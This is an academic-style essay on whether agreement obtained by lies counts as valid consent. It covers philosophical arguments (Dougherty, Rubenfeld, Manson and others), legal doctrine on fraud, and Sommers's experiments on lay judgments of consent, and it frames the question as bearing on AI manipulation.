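# Whether consent survives deception in ordinary judgment, and what this means for AI manipulation

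## What valid consent is, and how lying, deceiving and manipulating differ

Consent is the permission one person gives another to do something that would otherwise wrong them, such as operating on their body, entering their home or having sex with them. Most philosophers hold that the permission is void if the other person got it by lying about something that matters, and courts have often said the same. But experiments published since 2020 suggest that many people with no training in philosophy or law condemn the liar and still say that the deceived person consented. This disagreement matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems now advise and persuade people, and on a common view, manipulative persuasion makes consent invalid.

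### Assent and valid consent

In an experiment in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Roseanna Sommers asked participants about Marvin, who has ankle pain and is considering elective surgery to repair a tendon. He would refuse the operation if he had to pay for it himself. His doctor knows that his insurance won't cover it but tells him that it will, and Marvin agrees to the surgery. Most participants thought that he consented, at least to some degree, while most philosophers would say that he did not.

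The word "consent" has two meanings, which Peter Westen, in *Some Common Confusions About Consent in Rape Cases* (2004), calls factual and legal consent. A person factually consents when they choose something, whether because they want it, prefer it to the alternatives they think they face, or do not much mind it. They legally consent when the law treats what they did as enough to give the other party a defence, which normally means that they chose with enough competence, knowledge and freedom. Westen illustrates the difference with laws on sex with minors. Some jurisdictions say that an underage girl's consent "is no defense", and others say that she is "too young to consent". The legal effect is the same, but the first phrase refers to factual consent, which she can give, and the second to legal consent, which she cannot.

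The corresponding terms outside the law are assent and valid consent. Assent is saying or thinking yes, whatever brought it about. Valid consent is assent that changes what is permitted, so that an act which would have wronged the person no longer wrongs them in that way. Westen's legal consent does not match valid consent exactly, because it also includes fictions, which can apply even when nobody has assented to anything. An example is the old rule that a woman consents to sex with her husband by marrying him. Marvin plainly assented, but whether his assent was valid is in dispute. The term "deceived agreement" describes a yes like his while leaving that question open.

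Battery is intentionally touching someone without their authorisation. It requires no injury, so a surgeon who cuts into an unwilling patient commits battery even if the operation goes perfectly. The surgeon ordinarily has a duty not to cut Marvin, but Marvin's valid consent removes that duty, and the same incision is no longer battery. Valid consent can also change what other people ought to do. *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2022) gives the example of the police, whose obligation to arrest someone for sexual assault depends on whether the partner's consent was valid.

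The change is narrow, however. Consensual sex can still be adulterous, and a consensual operation can still be foolish. The surgeon's lie to Marvin was wrong whether or not Marvin's consent was valid. The question is whether the surgeon also wronged him by operating. Someone could think that Marvin validly consented and still think that the surgeon should never practise again.

### The standard view and its rationale

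On the standard view, the surgeon committed both wrongs. Assent is valid only if the person gives it freely, competently and knowingly. Coercion removes freedom, as when someone agrees to sex at gunpoint. Incapacity removes competence, as when a person with advanced dementia signs a will. Deception removes knowledge, and Marvin's case is meant to be an example. A Louisiana court wrote in 1921 that "consent induced by fraud is no consent at all". Judges do not always follow this rule, most notoriously when someone lied to obtain sex, but Sommers found support for it among writers as different as the libertarian Robert Nozick and the feminist legal scholars Susan Estrich and Robin West.

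Consent is usually thought to matter because of autonomy. People are entitled to decide for themselves what happens to their bodies and property, and consent expresses such a decision. DeGrazia and Millum argue that respect for autonomy is the basis of the requirement to ask competent patients before treating them. But a misled person does not know what they are deciding. As the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard writes, "If I am deceived, I don't know what I am consenting to." Joel Feinberg gives the example of a man who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs, believing it is salt. He chose to sprinkle the powder, but nobody would say that he chose to poison himself. Similarly, Marvin chose an operation that his insurer would pay for, but he was billed for the one he got. Tom Dougherty makes an argument of this kind about deal-breakers, which are facts that would have made the person refuse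 had they known them.

Courts have other reasons to treat agreement obtained by deception as void. Richard Posner argues that it costs a would-be fraudster less to refrain than it costs everyone else to take precautions, and it also seems wrong for a liar to profit from the lie. These are good reasons to let Marvin sue, but they would hold even if he had consented. Only the argument from autonomy implies that his agreement itself was defective.

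That argument also requires treating coercion and deception as the same sort of failure, though they differ from the victim's point of view. A person at gunpoint can see their options accurately, but those options are terrible. Marvin had acceptable options, including declining and going home, but he had a false belief about what accepting involved. Defenders of the standard view reply that in both cases somebody else has taken control of the decision. But people who have never read any philosophy may not group the two together.

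### Lies, other deceptions and two kinds of fraud

There is no universally accepted definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition is that to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending them to believe it. By this definition, the surgeon lied when he told Marvin "your insurance will cover this." He would still have lied if Marvin had not believed him. He would also have lied if the insurer had changed its policy that morning, making the statement true, because he believed it was false.

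Deceiving differs in both respects. On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. So deception has to succeed, but it does not require a false statement, or any statement at all. An unmarried person can deceive by wearing a wedding ring. People can also deceive by saying something true, which philosophers call paltering. In a standard example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. The surgeon could have paltered by truthfully telling Marvin that insurers usually pay for this operation.

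Lies also differ in what they are about. A material lie is about something that matters to this particular person's decision, even if the truth would not change that decision. Marvin, for example, might care about the length of the hospital stay without being willing to cancel over it. An essential lie is about what the act itself is. Sommers wrote a case to separate the two. Brett volunteers to let a professor of medicine examine him in front of students because he wants to spend his time where it will do the most good. In one version, the professor falsely says that the students will learn something new from the examination. This lie is material, but the professor still performs the examination he described. In the other version, the professor says that he will examine Brett's abdomen, and then examines his ears. This lie is essential, though Brett presumably doesn't care much which part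 of him the students look at.

Lawyers have older terms for roughly the same contrast. Fraud in the factum is deception about the nature of the act, as when a surgeon gets a patient to agree to an ankle repair while planning to operate on the knee, and then does so. Fraud in the inducement is deception about a reason for agreeing to the act, such as the lie about Marvin's insurance. Under the common-law doctrine that uses these labels, only fraud in the factum defeats consent, which departs from the standard view. Critics have objected that the line depends on how one describes the act. Marvin got what he agreed to if that was "ankle surgery", but not if it was "ankle surgery at the insurer's expense", and it is hard to find a principle for choosing between these descriptions.

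### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Rational persuasion influences a person by giving them relevant facts and sound reasons to assess. If a surgeon tells Marvin the likely benefits, risks and true cost and lets him weigh them, the surgeon is persuading him rationally, even while hoping for a particular answer.

Manipulation is harder to define. A working definition is influence that tricks, pressures or bypasses a person's judgment, and that is neither rational persuasion nor force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists everyday tactics that people call manipulation: making someone feel guilty about their preference, nagging, exaggerating the advantages of one option, threatening to sulk, and getting someone to doubt their own judgment so that they will rely on yours. Several of these require no false statement, and the target of a guilt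 trip often knows what is happening. Manipulation can therefore occur without deception, although lying is one of the most useful ways to manipulate someone.

Without its second half, the working definition would cover too much. Dressing smartly for an interview is neither an argument nor a threat, yet few people would call it manipulative. But "tricks, pressures or bypasses" only lists things that manipulators do, without explaining what they have in common. Philosophers have tried to build a full theory on each item and have run into counterexamples every time. *An Elusive Concept* (2025) reviews these attempts and raises the suspicion that no definition will capture manipulation.

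Some hard cases involve only accurate information. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. There is no consensus on whether a surgeon who picks the first phrasing for that reason is manipulating the patient. But medical ethicists widely accept that manipulative influence undermines the validity of the resulting consent, which is why research on consent looks relevant to manipulation.

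### How researchers study the lay concept

Philosophers usually test claims about consent by imagining a case and reporting what seems right to them. A vignette study presents the case as a short story to a large number of people. Kevin Tobia (2022), in *Experimental Jurisprudence*, illustrates the method with a study of intention by Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde. Participants read about a mayor who builds a highway and says he does not care about the environment. In one version the construction will disturb some animals, and in the other it will kill them. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version and asked everyone whether the mayor harmed the environment intentionally. Those who read that the animals would die agreed more strongly that he did. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference between the stories best explains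 the difference in their answers. A philosopher working alone, who knows both versions and probably has a theory, would find such an effect hard to detect.

This kind of research belongs to experimental jurisprudence, which Tobia defines as scholarship that uses empirical data, typically from experiments, to address jurisprudential questions. Jurisprudence here means the theory of law and of the concepts law relies on, such as intent, causation and consent.

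Sommers designed her consent vignettes to give defenders of the standard view as little room as possible to explain away the results. In each one, the deceiver knows about the other person's deal-breaker and tells an outright lie about a matter of fact, and the other person says yes in reliance on the lie. None of the vignettes involves omissions, exaggerations or broken promises. The participants were adults in the United States recruited online, and in many of the studies they answered a question such as "Did Marvin consent?" on a sliding scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The design makes for a clean test of lies, but the results may not carry over to palters or to silence.

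A more serious worry is that participants may misunderstand the question. Westen discusses a grand jury in Austin, Texas, which declined to indict a man who had broken into a woman's apartment and had intercourse with her at knifepoint. The jurors reasoned that she had consented because she agreed to submit if he wore a condom. Westen thinks they were more likely confused than morally perverse. In his view, she had assented only in the sense that she preferred this to something worse, and the jurors mistook that for the kind of consent that provides a defence. Participants who say that Marvin consented could be making the same mistake and mean only that he said yes.

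Researchers can check this in several ways. They can compare a yes obtained by a lie with a yes obtained by a threat, since both are assent. They can ask about consequences, such as whether the surgeon deserves punishment for operating, rather than for lying. Or they can avoid the technical phrase "valid consent" and ask about it indirectly. In a later study with a different story about Marvin, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers asked people how much they agreed that the doctor "had Marvin's permission to proceed with the surgery", and that Marvin's yes "didn't count as consent".

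Even a perfect measurement of the lay concept of consent would not show that laypeople are right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025), most scholars in the field think a match with ordinary thinking is at most one reason for the law to adopt a concept, and that other reasons can outweigh it. Sommers herself does not think the law should simply adopt the lay concept of consent. We therefore need to ask separately what laypeople think deception does to consent, and whether an AI system can use their answer to determine when its own persuasion of a user is manipulative.

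## The argument that a lie about a deal-breaker defeats consent

The standard view implies that Marvin's surgeon operated without valid consent, and it seems to imply the same about many seductions. Most people resist the second conclusion. They may think it sleazy to lie about one's job or feelings to sleep with someone, but they don't put it in the same category as sex against a person's will. Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, argues that they should take such lies much more seriously. His reasoning, which he illustrates most clearly with an example about a dog, does not depend on anything specific to sex.

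Aisha asks an acquaintance to let her dog into his flat. She knows that he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him that the dog is a Great Dane, and he hands over the key. When he comes home to a Chihuahua and protests, she answers that he agreed to let her dog in. Dougherty thinks this answer fails. The man agreed to admit a Great Dane, and Aisha has in effect trespassed. The explanation runs as follows:

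1. Consent gives up only those rights that the person intends to give up.
2. A person with a deal-breaker does not intend to give up their right against an act that has the deal-breaking feature.
3. So if someone hides that feature by deception and goes ahead, they act without the person's valid consent.

The argument does not depend on how much other people would care about the feature. A lie about pets can defeat consent as surely as a lie about surgery, provided that the truth would have led this particular person to refuse. This condition excludes many lies. For example, someone might pretend to like a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation that eventually leads to sex. The stranger's consent stands if knowing that the person didn't like the umbrella would not have changed their mind.

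Dougherty thinks that how wrong it is to act without someone's consent depends on how important the violated right is, and that rights over one's body matter far more than rights over one's flat. He infers that deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong even if the victim never finds out and suffers no other harm. He gives the example of a carer who has sex with a comatose patient and leaves no trace. Almost everyone would condemn this severely, so the wrong cannot consist only in distress or injury. Jubb (2017), in *Consent and Deception*, replies that deception need not seriously undermine consent, and that we can still treat some sexual lies as much worse than others.

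### Why he counts every feature

People who take the lenient view usually make two exceptions. They agree that a man does not have a woman's valid consent if he impersonates her husband or passes off sex as a medical procedure. So they need to distinguish the core features of a sexual encounter from the peripheral ones, and hold that only deception about the core features defeats consent.

Dougherty doubts that anyone can draw an acceptable line between core and peripheral features of a partner. He imagines Victoria, who wants to sleep only with someone who shares her love of peace and animals. Chloe is a soldier who likes animals "only to eat or to hunt", but she claims to be an animal lover who was in a war zone as a humanitarian. People disagree about whether a partner's profession, religion or political allegiance is core, and Dougherty thinks they are really disagreeing about which reasons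 for refusing sex are good ones. But a person doesn't need a good reason to refuse. If Victoria gets to decide whom she sleeps with, she also gets to decide which facts about that person matter.

A defender of the distinction could accept this and say that what is core varies from person to person. But the most natural test of what is core for Victoria is whether it made a difference to her decision, and a deal-breaker does by definition. Another proposal is that lies defeat consent only when they are unexpected, since everyone knows that people exaggerate on dates. Dougherty answers that how common a wrong is does not affect whether the victim consented to it. If men often impersonated women's husbands, the women they deceived still would not have consented.

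This seems to be a sound objection to any fixed list of important features, but it does not show that all deal-breakers are alike. Neil Manson, a philosopher at Lancaster, later attacked the argument on this point.

### What the deceived person intended

Dougherty supports the first premise by comparing consent with promising. Promises bind people to what they meant to promise. Consent releases others from obligations much as promises create them, so one would expect consent to work the same way. The premise also fits the idea that people are sovereign over their bodies and property.

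Still, consent involves two people, and the person receiving it cannot see the other's intentions. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, by Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum, describes a patient, Vincent, who agrees to let a doctor insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He pictures an ordinary syringe. The needle is much wider, as the consent form says, and he would have refused had he known. By Dougherty's reasoning, Vincent did not consent. Bromwich and Millum instead argue that what a person consents to depends on what the two people successfully communicated, and people can communicate successfully while picturing different things. If a friend texts that she is waiting outside in her car, she has communicated this even if you were expecting a different car.

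Tilton and Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, also focus on what was agreed to. They hold that a deceived person may have given valid consent, but to something other than what happened. On their account, the conventions of language help determine what the agreement covered. Secretly removing a condom falls outside the agreement, but an act is not excluded from it merely because someone told a white lie.

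The second premise is more doubtful. Dougherty plausibly claims that intentions have unspoken limits. Someone who plans to buy a puppy does not intend to buy a rabid one, even if she has never thought about rabies. But he then adopts a much stronger test, on which an act is consensual only if the person would still be happy to go along with it if they were aware of any of its features. This treats what someone would have decided as what they intended.

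One of Dougherty's own cases shows how demanding the test is. Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney did not validly consent. He argues that if Candace had known about Stalin and kept quiet, knowing that Courtney would object, we would say that Candace lacked Courtney's consent. Whether Courtney consents depends on her state of mind, not Candace's, and her state of mind is the same in both versions, so she does not consent in either. Candace seems innocent in the original story because her ignorance excuses her.

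Manson (2017), in *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex*, offers a different reading of such cases. In his example, a woman often sees a man called Bob wandering the streets at night, unkempt and underdressed. She assumes he is homeless and leaves out a package of clothes labelled for him. Bob, who is actually a well-paid professor of logic, takes the clothes. Manson thinks Bob had her permission, although she would not have given it had she known the truth. She intended to permit Bob in particular to take them, because she assumed he was homeless. A sign offering free clothes to the homeless would instead permit anyone of that type, and nobody else. Consent to surgery by whichever qualified surgeon is on duty likewise covers anyone of a certain type, but consent to sex is normally given to a particular individual, as the woman's permission was.

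If Manson is right, a false assumption can be decisive without limiting what the person permits. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, raise further difficulties for Dougherty's test. A person might tell the truth about being married, and his partner might go ahead against her principles and feel far worse afterwards than she expected. She would have refused had she known how it would feel, but it is hard to believe that he acted without her consent. The test also seems to demand too much checking. A doctor must assess whether a patient with a head injury is fit to decide, because there is a substantial chance that he is not. Near strangers on a successful first date probably each have some undiscovered deal-breaker, so on Dougherty's test the same reasoning would require them to spend an hour or so going through possible ones. Facts can also offset one another. Someone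 might refuse on learning that her partner has bad taste in television, but agree again on learning that he stands up to bullies. She would agree if she knew neither fact or both, so it is unclear why her answer when she knows only the first should decide the matter.

These objections seem to me to defeat the second premise as Dougherty states it.

But these cases mostly concern innocent mistakes. Unlike Bob, Aisha lied, and it still seems that she had no right to bring her dog in. Even if the man permitted that particular dog on the assumption that it was a Great Dane, something about her lying seems to invalidate his permission.

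### Strong and weak deal-breakers

Manson suggests that deception, like coercion, can make a decision less voluntary by degrees. Suppose a woman prefers not to sleep with older men, and a man dyes his hair to look younger. She would have turned him down had she known his age, but only just, and in slightly different circumstances she would have revised her preference. In a second case, a man lies about his faith to a devout woman who would rather die than sleep with someone outside her religion. Manson calls the first deal-breaker weak and the second strong, and he thinks a defender of the lenient view can say that only deception about strong deal-breakers invalidates consent. Since most people probably care less about hair colour than about identity, this would explain why lies about hair usually seem minor. He defends the theory only against Dougherty's objections and does not claim to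 show that it is correct.

Bromwich and Millum reply that it makes no difference how easily the person might have felt otherwise. Imagine that Marvin would have paid for the surgery himself if he had been in a slightly better mood that day. He wasn't, and the surgeon's lie got him onto the operating table just as effectively as if no mood would have made him willing to pay. Weak threats do differ from strong ones, but that is because we can reasonably expect people to resist a weak threat. The reply works against Manson's measure of strength, which is how different things would have to be for the person to agree. It has less force against a theory that measures strength by how much the person actually cares.

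### Control over the decision

Bromwich and Millum agree with Dougherty that a lie about a deal-breaker can invalidate consent even when the deal-breaker seems trivial. Dougherty explains this by asking what the person giving consent would need to understand. Bromwich and Millum think he should instead ask what the person receiving consent knows and ought to disclose.

Bromwich and Millum compare two ways in which Yadira might get fifty dollars from Dashawn. She could threaten to post intimate pictures of him online. Or, knowing that he worries about refugees, she could say she is collecting for a charity that helps refugee children, and keep the money. She has no right to threaten him or to give him false information about how he is spending his money. In both cases she picks something she has reason to believe will settle his decision, and it does. They conclude that she has illegitimately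 controlled the decision, so his agreement is not voluntary.

This account deals with the skis case more easily. Candace knows no more about the skis' history than Courtney does, so she cannot use it to control Courtney, and Courtney's consent is valid. Later regret does not matter either, because it cannot change who controlled the decision when the person made it. The account also makes validity depend partly on what the deceiver had reason to believe. If Chloe lied about her career only to avoid an awkward conversation, and had no reason to suspect that Victoria cared, Bromwich and Millum's explanation would not apply, but Dougherty would still say that Victoria had not consented.

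Even this account relies on a distinction between being controlled by a deceiver and being ignorant of the facts. Taylor (2024) makes that distinction explicit in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* (*Social Philosophy and Policy*). Taylor imagines a patient who will take a blood pressure drug only if it has no sexual side effects. His doctor knows that it commonly causes erectile dysfunction but tells him that it doesn't. A second doctor tells her patient the same thing and believes it. Both patients have the same false belief, but Taylor thinks only the first has lost any autonomy, because only the first doctor has directed her patient's decision. A third doctor knows about the side effect but gives her patient an incomplete list out of laziness, not caring whether he takes the drug. Taylor uses this case to argue that knowing a fact and failing to disclose it is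 not enough to usurp someone's autonomy.

On this view, false beliefs do not compromise autonomy at all. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they believe the Bible forbids them, and Catholics accept transfusions because they believe it doesn't. At least one group is wrong, but members of both seem to be directing their own lives. Taylor also describes Seamus, a Scot who learned about American wildlife from cartoons and thinks raccoons are a few inches long. When he sees ordinary raccoons, he calls the police to report monsters. Taylor argues that the actual size of raccoons, which makes Seamus's belief false, cannot determine whether he directed his own action.

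The raccoon argument is less decisive than the contrast between the doctors. A false belief is a mismatch between Seamus's mind and the world, so it is partly a fact about Seamus. Someone who thinks autonomy requires doing what one set out to do can say that Seamus failed to do so. Taylor also holds that consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does, so a person can autonomously say yes without consenting. His dissent therefore undercuts a common reason for the standard view but does not reverse its verdict on Marvin, whose surgeon was in the same position as the first doctor.

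### Rubenfeld's riddle

In law, the dispute is about which agreements courts should recognise. In *The Riddle of Rape-by-Deception and the Myth of Sexual Autonomy*, Rubenfeld (2013) begins with two propositions widely accepted in American law. The first is that consent obtained by fraud is not consent, so someone who enters a house by posing as a meter reader commits trespass, and a man who touches a woman while posing as a doctor commits battery. The second is that rape is sex without consent. Together they imply that sex obtained by a material lie is rape, but courts seldom reach that conclusion.

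In 2010, a court in Jerusalem ruled that such a lie defeated consent and convicted a man of rape for posing as a Jewish bachelor interested in a serious relationship. He denied having claimed to be Jewish, and Israel's Supreme Court later reduced his sentence. English and American courts have generally recognised rape by deception only when a man passes off sex as a medical procedure or impersonates the woman's husband. American courts usually justify excluding other deceptions by saying that rape requires force, and fraud is not force. But many scholars want to abolish the force requirement, because it excludes people who submit under other kinds of pressure.

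Courts and commentators also appeal to the distinction between fraud in the factum and fraud in the inducement. Rubenfeld thinks it explains very little. The false meter reader is open about coming in and lies only about his reason, but he is still a trespasser. A woman who sleeps with a man posing as her husband knows she is having sex. If his identity is still part of the nature of the act, it is unclear why a man's marital status is not.

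Rubenfeld's own explanation is historical. Traditional rape law protected women's virtue, and a woman lost her virtue by knowingly having sex outside marriage. If she agreed to that, the man's lies about his wealth or intentions made no legal difference. In the two exceptional cases she had not agreed to it, because she believed she was with her husband or undergoing treatment. This explains the pattern well, but it gives a modern court no reason to preserve it.

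Rubenfeld concludes that the law should stop treating rape as a violation of sexual autonomy and stop defining it simply as sex without consent. He proposes that rape violates a right to self-possession, meaning physical control of one's own body, as slavery and torture do. A person deceived into sex keeps that control, so on this view the deception is not rape. He acknowledges the unwelcome implication that the force requirement may have been right after all.

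In *No Way Around Consent*, Dougherty (2013) replies that Rubenfeld's proposal still depends on consent. Some people willingly give up physical control during sex, for instance by agreeing to restraint, and Rubenfeld has to ask whether they consented to it. A lie can invalidate that consent too, so a false claim to have gone to Yale could turn sex into rape if the couple used restraints, but not otherwise. The proposal would also spare people whom almost everyone would want to punish. Daniel Boro, for example, posed as a doctor and persuaded women that they had a fatal disease and that sex with him would cure it, but the women kept physical control of their bodies throughout.

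Dougherty thinks Rubenfeld has identified the choice correctly, but he reluctantly makes the opposite one. He would treat sex obtained by any material deception as a serious wrong, though he allows that the law could grade it below violent rape or give it another name. He is not certain that it should be a crime, because such deception is hard to prove and a suitable statute is hard to draft. Someone can therefore accept his whole argument about consent and still not want prosecutors to enforce it.

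Courts sometimes let deceived consent stand outside rape law too, although Rubenfeld describes rape law as nearly alone in doing so. He quotes a 2008 federal appeals court decision that called consent "induced by an officer's misrepresentation" ineffective. But in *Lewis v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had invited an undercover narcotics agent into his home, believing the agent was a customer. The Court ruled that the agent's lie about who he was did not make his entry unlawful.

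Medicine may be another exception. Connecticut's Supreme Court held in 2006 that the only facts material to informed consent are the nature of the procedure, its risks, its expected benefits and the alternatives. Rubenfeld grants, for the sake of argument, that a patient's consent to surgery might therefore survive her surgeon's false claim to be single and interested in her. The list also omits cost, so a court that applied it strictly might uphold Marvin's consent. But a rule about what doctors must disclose does not necessarily protect a doctor who lies. Rubenfeld argues that each area of law protects a particular interest, and only lies relevant to that interest invalidate consent. He adds that a partner's marital status is plainly relevant to a decision about sex. An old concern with women's virtue cannot explain why courts tolerate an undercover agent's lie. Sommers has proposed a more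 general explanation of the riddle, that the law partly reflects how ordinary people think about consent.

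## Experiments on whether laypeople count deceived agreement as consent

Sommers's explanation of the riddle depends on the claim that ordinary people think someone who agrees because of a lie can still be consenting. She tested this claim in a series of studies, first by asking people about a wide range of lies. In the second and third studies, she examined what people mean when they say that the victim consented.

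### Ratings of consent after a lie

Sommers showed 100 people a story in which Ellen and Frank meet in a night class and go on several dates. Ellen makes clear that she won't sleep with married men. When she asks Frank whether he is married, he lies and says no, and she agrees to sleep with him. Sommers asked participants whether Ellen gave consent, and they answered from 0 to 100 on an unmarked slider that started at 50.

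The average answer was 77. Nearly a third of participants chose 100, and only 12% answered below 50. Sommers thinks many consent theorists would have chosen 0, but just four participants did.

Other groups read about other outright lies, all concerning known deal-breakers. The table gives the results for six of the stories. The last column is the standard deviation, which measures how far the answers spread around the mean.

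| What the lie was about | Participants | Mean consent rating (0–100) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police: what they are searching for | 58 | 82 | 25 |
| Sex: marital status | 100 | 77 | 27 |
| House sale: termites | 48 | 73 | 31 |
| Research: purpose of the study | 51 | 73 | 34 |
| Elective surgery: insurance cover | 97 | 67 | 40 |
| Sex: HIV status (partner infected) | 52 | 49 | 42 |

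In the police story, officers tell Johnny that they are looking only for drugs. He has no drugs, so he lets them in. But the officers are really looking for guns, and he has two illegal ones under his bed. Sommers modelled this on a case in which a federal appeals court held the search involuntary, yet the story received the highest rating in the table. In the research story, Deborah will take part in a study only if it serves an important cause, such as curing a serious illness. The investigator tells her that he is studying Alzheimer's disease, but he is actually studying whether men are innately better than women at mathematics. In the house sale, the owner tells a couple that there are no termites, knowing that they would not buy a house with a termite problem.

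For the story about Marvin's surgery, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 66% of participants "affirmed that Marvin consented", but this counts everyone who gave a rating above 50, from people who moved the slider slightly to the right to the 35% who moved it all the way. Making the patient a wealthy executive changed little; the mean rating was 69.

Sommers also tested several other lies told to get sex. The mean ratings ranged from 62, when a man hid his criminal record, to 90, when a man hid that he was bisexual. The rating of 90 may partly reflect little sympathy for a woman who refuses to date bisexual men. A similar lack of sympathy is very unlikely to explain why most participants thought Ellen consented, because her objection was to married men.

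The HIV story was an attempt to find a lower limit. Allison says she will not sleep with anyone who has HIV. Rafael knows he has it but tells her he recently tested negative, and she catches the virus from him. The mean fell to 49, and when Sommers asked for a yes-or-no answer, 60% said Rafael had not raped her. Some of these participants judged his conduct extremely harshly. One thought it was attempted murder or some kind of assault, but wrote that "the HIV aspect is another scenario entirely."

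Most of these participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. As a check, Sommers recruited 252 people through a different company, which supplied a sample matching US demographics. She dropped those who failed an attention check, leaving 231. They judged five of the stories: Ellen's, Marvin's, Johnny's, Deborah's and the house sale. In all five, most participants thought the victim had consented, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the five domains. This matters for Rubenfeld's riddle because it suggests that the leniency is not specific to sex.

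### Condemnation of the liar

People still disapprove of the lies. On scales from 0 to 100, those who read about Ellen and Frank gave his behaviour an average of 85 for wrongness and Frank himself an average of 13 for likeability. When Sommers reversed the roles for another group, so that Ellen lied to Frank about being married, the answers did not differ significantly.

So people who think Ellen consented are not simply expressing approval of how things went, but they might still be adjusting their answers to reach a conclusion they like. For example, someone who wants a criminal punished has a reason to say the criminal consented to the search that caught him. Sommers tested this with a story about William, who has no weapons but has something on his laptop that he wants to hide. Police tell him they are looking only for weapons, and he lets them in. They then search the laptop. In one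 version they find child pornography that he made, and in the other a bootleg recording of a Broadway musical.

Participants thought much worse of William in the first version, rating him 86 out of 100 for being a bad person, compared with 44 in the second. But their consent ratings were 72 in the first version and 78 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The theory that people find consent when it helps to convict someone predicts the opposite, a higher consent rating in the first version.

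Whether a lie leads to harm also seems to matter little. The mean was 49 when Allison caught HIV and 54 when she did not, which is not a significant difference. For a patient whose surgeon had lied about insurance, the mean was 71 when he developed an infection after the operation and 68 when he recovered well.

### Whether the agreement changes how people judge the act

If people think Marvin's consent was valid, they should blame his surgeon less for the operation itself than if Marvin had refused. Sommers tested this prediction in her second study.

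Sophia is about to have surgery on her left ankle, and her surgeon offers to fix a bunion on her right foot while she is under anaesthetic. She tells him she wants this only if her insurance covers it. In one version, the surgeon truthfully says that it doesn't, and she says no. In the other, he lies and says that it does, and she says yes. In both versions he fixes the bunion, knowing that she will have to pay.

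Each of the 101 participants read one version. The average consent rating was 42 after the lie and 8 after the refusal. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the surgeon should be punished "for performing an operation on Sophia against her wishes", with averages of 5.0 after the lie and 6.2 after the refusal. Both differences were statistically significant.

In a more direct test, participants rated their agreement that, to the extent the surgeon did something wrong, it was lying and not operating. Average agreement was 5.5 among those who read about the lie and 3.8 among those who read about the refusal. People who think a deceived patient has waived her right not to be operated on would answer this way.

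But the remaining results are less favourable to Sommers's interpretation. She gave participants the definition of battery and asked them to imagine being on a jury. After the lie, 60% said the surgeon had committed battery, compared with 69% after the refusal, and the difference was not significant. With about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of this size, and a 0–100 scale for battery did show one, with means of 52 and 69. Still, most of those who read about the lie thought the surgeon had touched Sophia without authorisation, which is hard to reconcile with thinking her consent was valid.

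The punishment ratings raise a similar problem. Four is the midpoint of the scale, so an average of 5.0 means people tended to agree that the surgeon should be punished for operating, even though Sophia had said yes. Sommers calls deceived agreement "morally transformative" because it makes the act seem less wrong, but valid consent should do more, since it removes one kind of wrong completely.

Someone who accepts the standard view could also explain why the operation seemed worse after a refusal. A burglar who breaks into a house after the owner tells him to keep out and a con man who talks his way in both lack valid permission, but the burglar has also openly defied the owner. Similarly, participants may have thought that neither surgeon had valid consent, and that overriding an explicit "no" made matters worse.

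Participants agreed strongly that the surgeon should be punished for lying to Sophia when he had lied, with an average of 6.5, but the average was oddly high, at 6.0, even when he had told her the truth about her insurance. Perhaps they thought he had deceived her by letting her believe he would respect her refusal. Or perhaps they were angry with him and expressed it on every question about punishment. If so, their answers about punishing him for operating may also reflect that anger, and not only their judgment of the operation.

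Sommers's other test of the same idea gave clearer results. In it, John has just come back from Miami, and Emily won't sleep with him unless he has been tested for Zika, a virus that can spread through sex. The couple have a practice of waking each other by starting to have sex, and John asks whether she would like this in the morning. He hasn't been tested. In one version he admits this and she says no, and in the other he claims to be clean and she says yes. In both versions, he starts to have sex with her the next morning while she is asleep.

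On the 1–7 scale, agreement that what happened was consensual averaged 4.8 after the lie and 2.6 after the refusal. Agreement that John raped Emily averaged 2.2 after the lie and 4.5 after the refusal, and agreement that he should be punished for penetrating her against her wishes averaged 3.5 and 4.9. After the lie, the typical participant leaned towards saying that the sex was consensual and that John should not be punished for it. Participants may have imagined John using force when Emily had refused, so Sommers wrote the bunion story, in which the patient is unconscious either way.

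So there is good evidence that people treat a yes obtained by deception as better than a no. The evidence that they treat it as fully valid is good in Emily's case but weak in Sophia's. Sophia's consent rating was about 25 points lower than Marvin's, a gap too large to be due to chance. The reason is unclear, since both surgeons told the same lie about insurance. Sophia's yes might sound conditional because she states her condition aloud to the surgeon, but Ellen and Emily state theirs too.

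### Whether participants meant only that the person said yes

Another possible explanation for the consent ratings in the second study is simply that Sophia says yes in one version and no in the other. Participants may have taken "consent" to mean assent, as the Texas grand jurors did in Westen's account.

Sommers's third study compares agreement obtained by deception with agreement obtained by a threat. Kevin wants to sleep with Ann. In one version, Ann has said that she won't sleep with a married man, and Kevin falsely tells her that he is not married. In the other, Kevin threatens to spread an embarrassing secret she once told him unless she sleeps with him. Ann sleeps with him in both versions. If "consent" just meant assent, participants should have rated the two versions similarly.

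They did not. Among 111 participants, the average was 76 for the lie and 31 for the blackmail.

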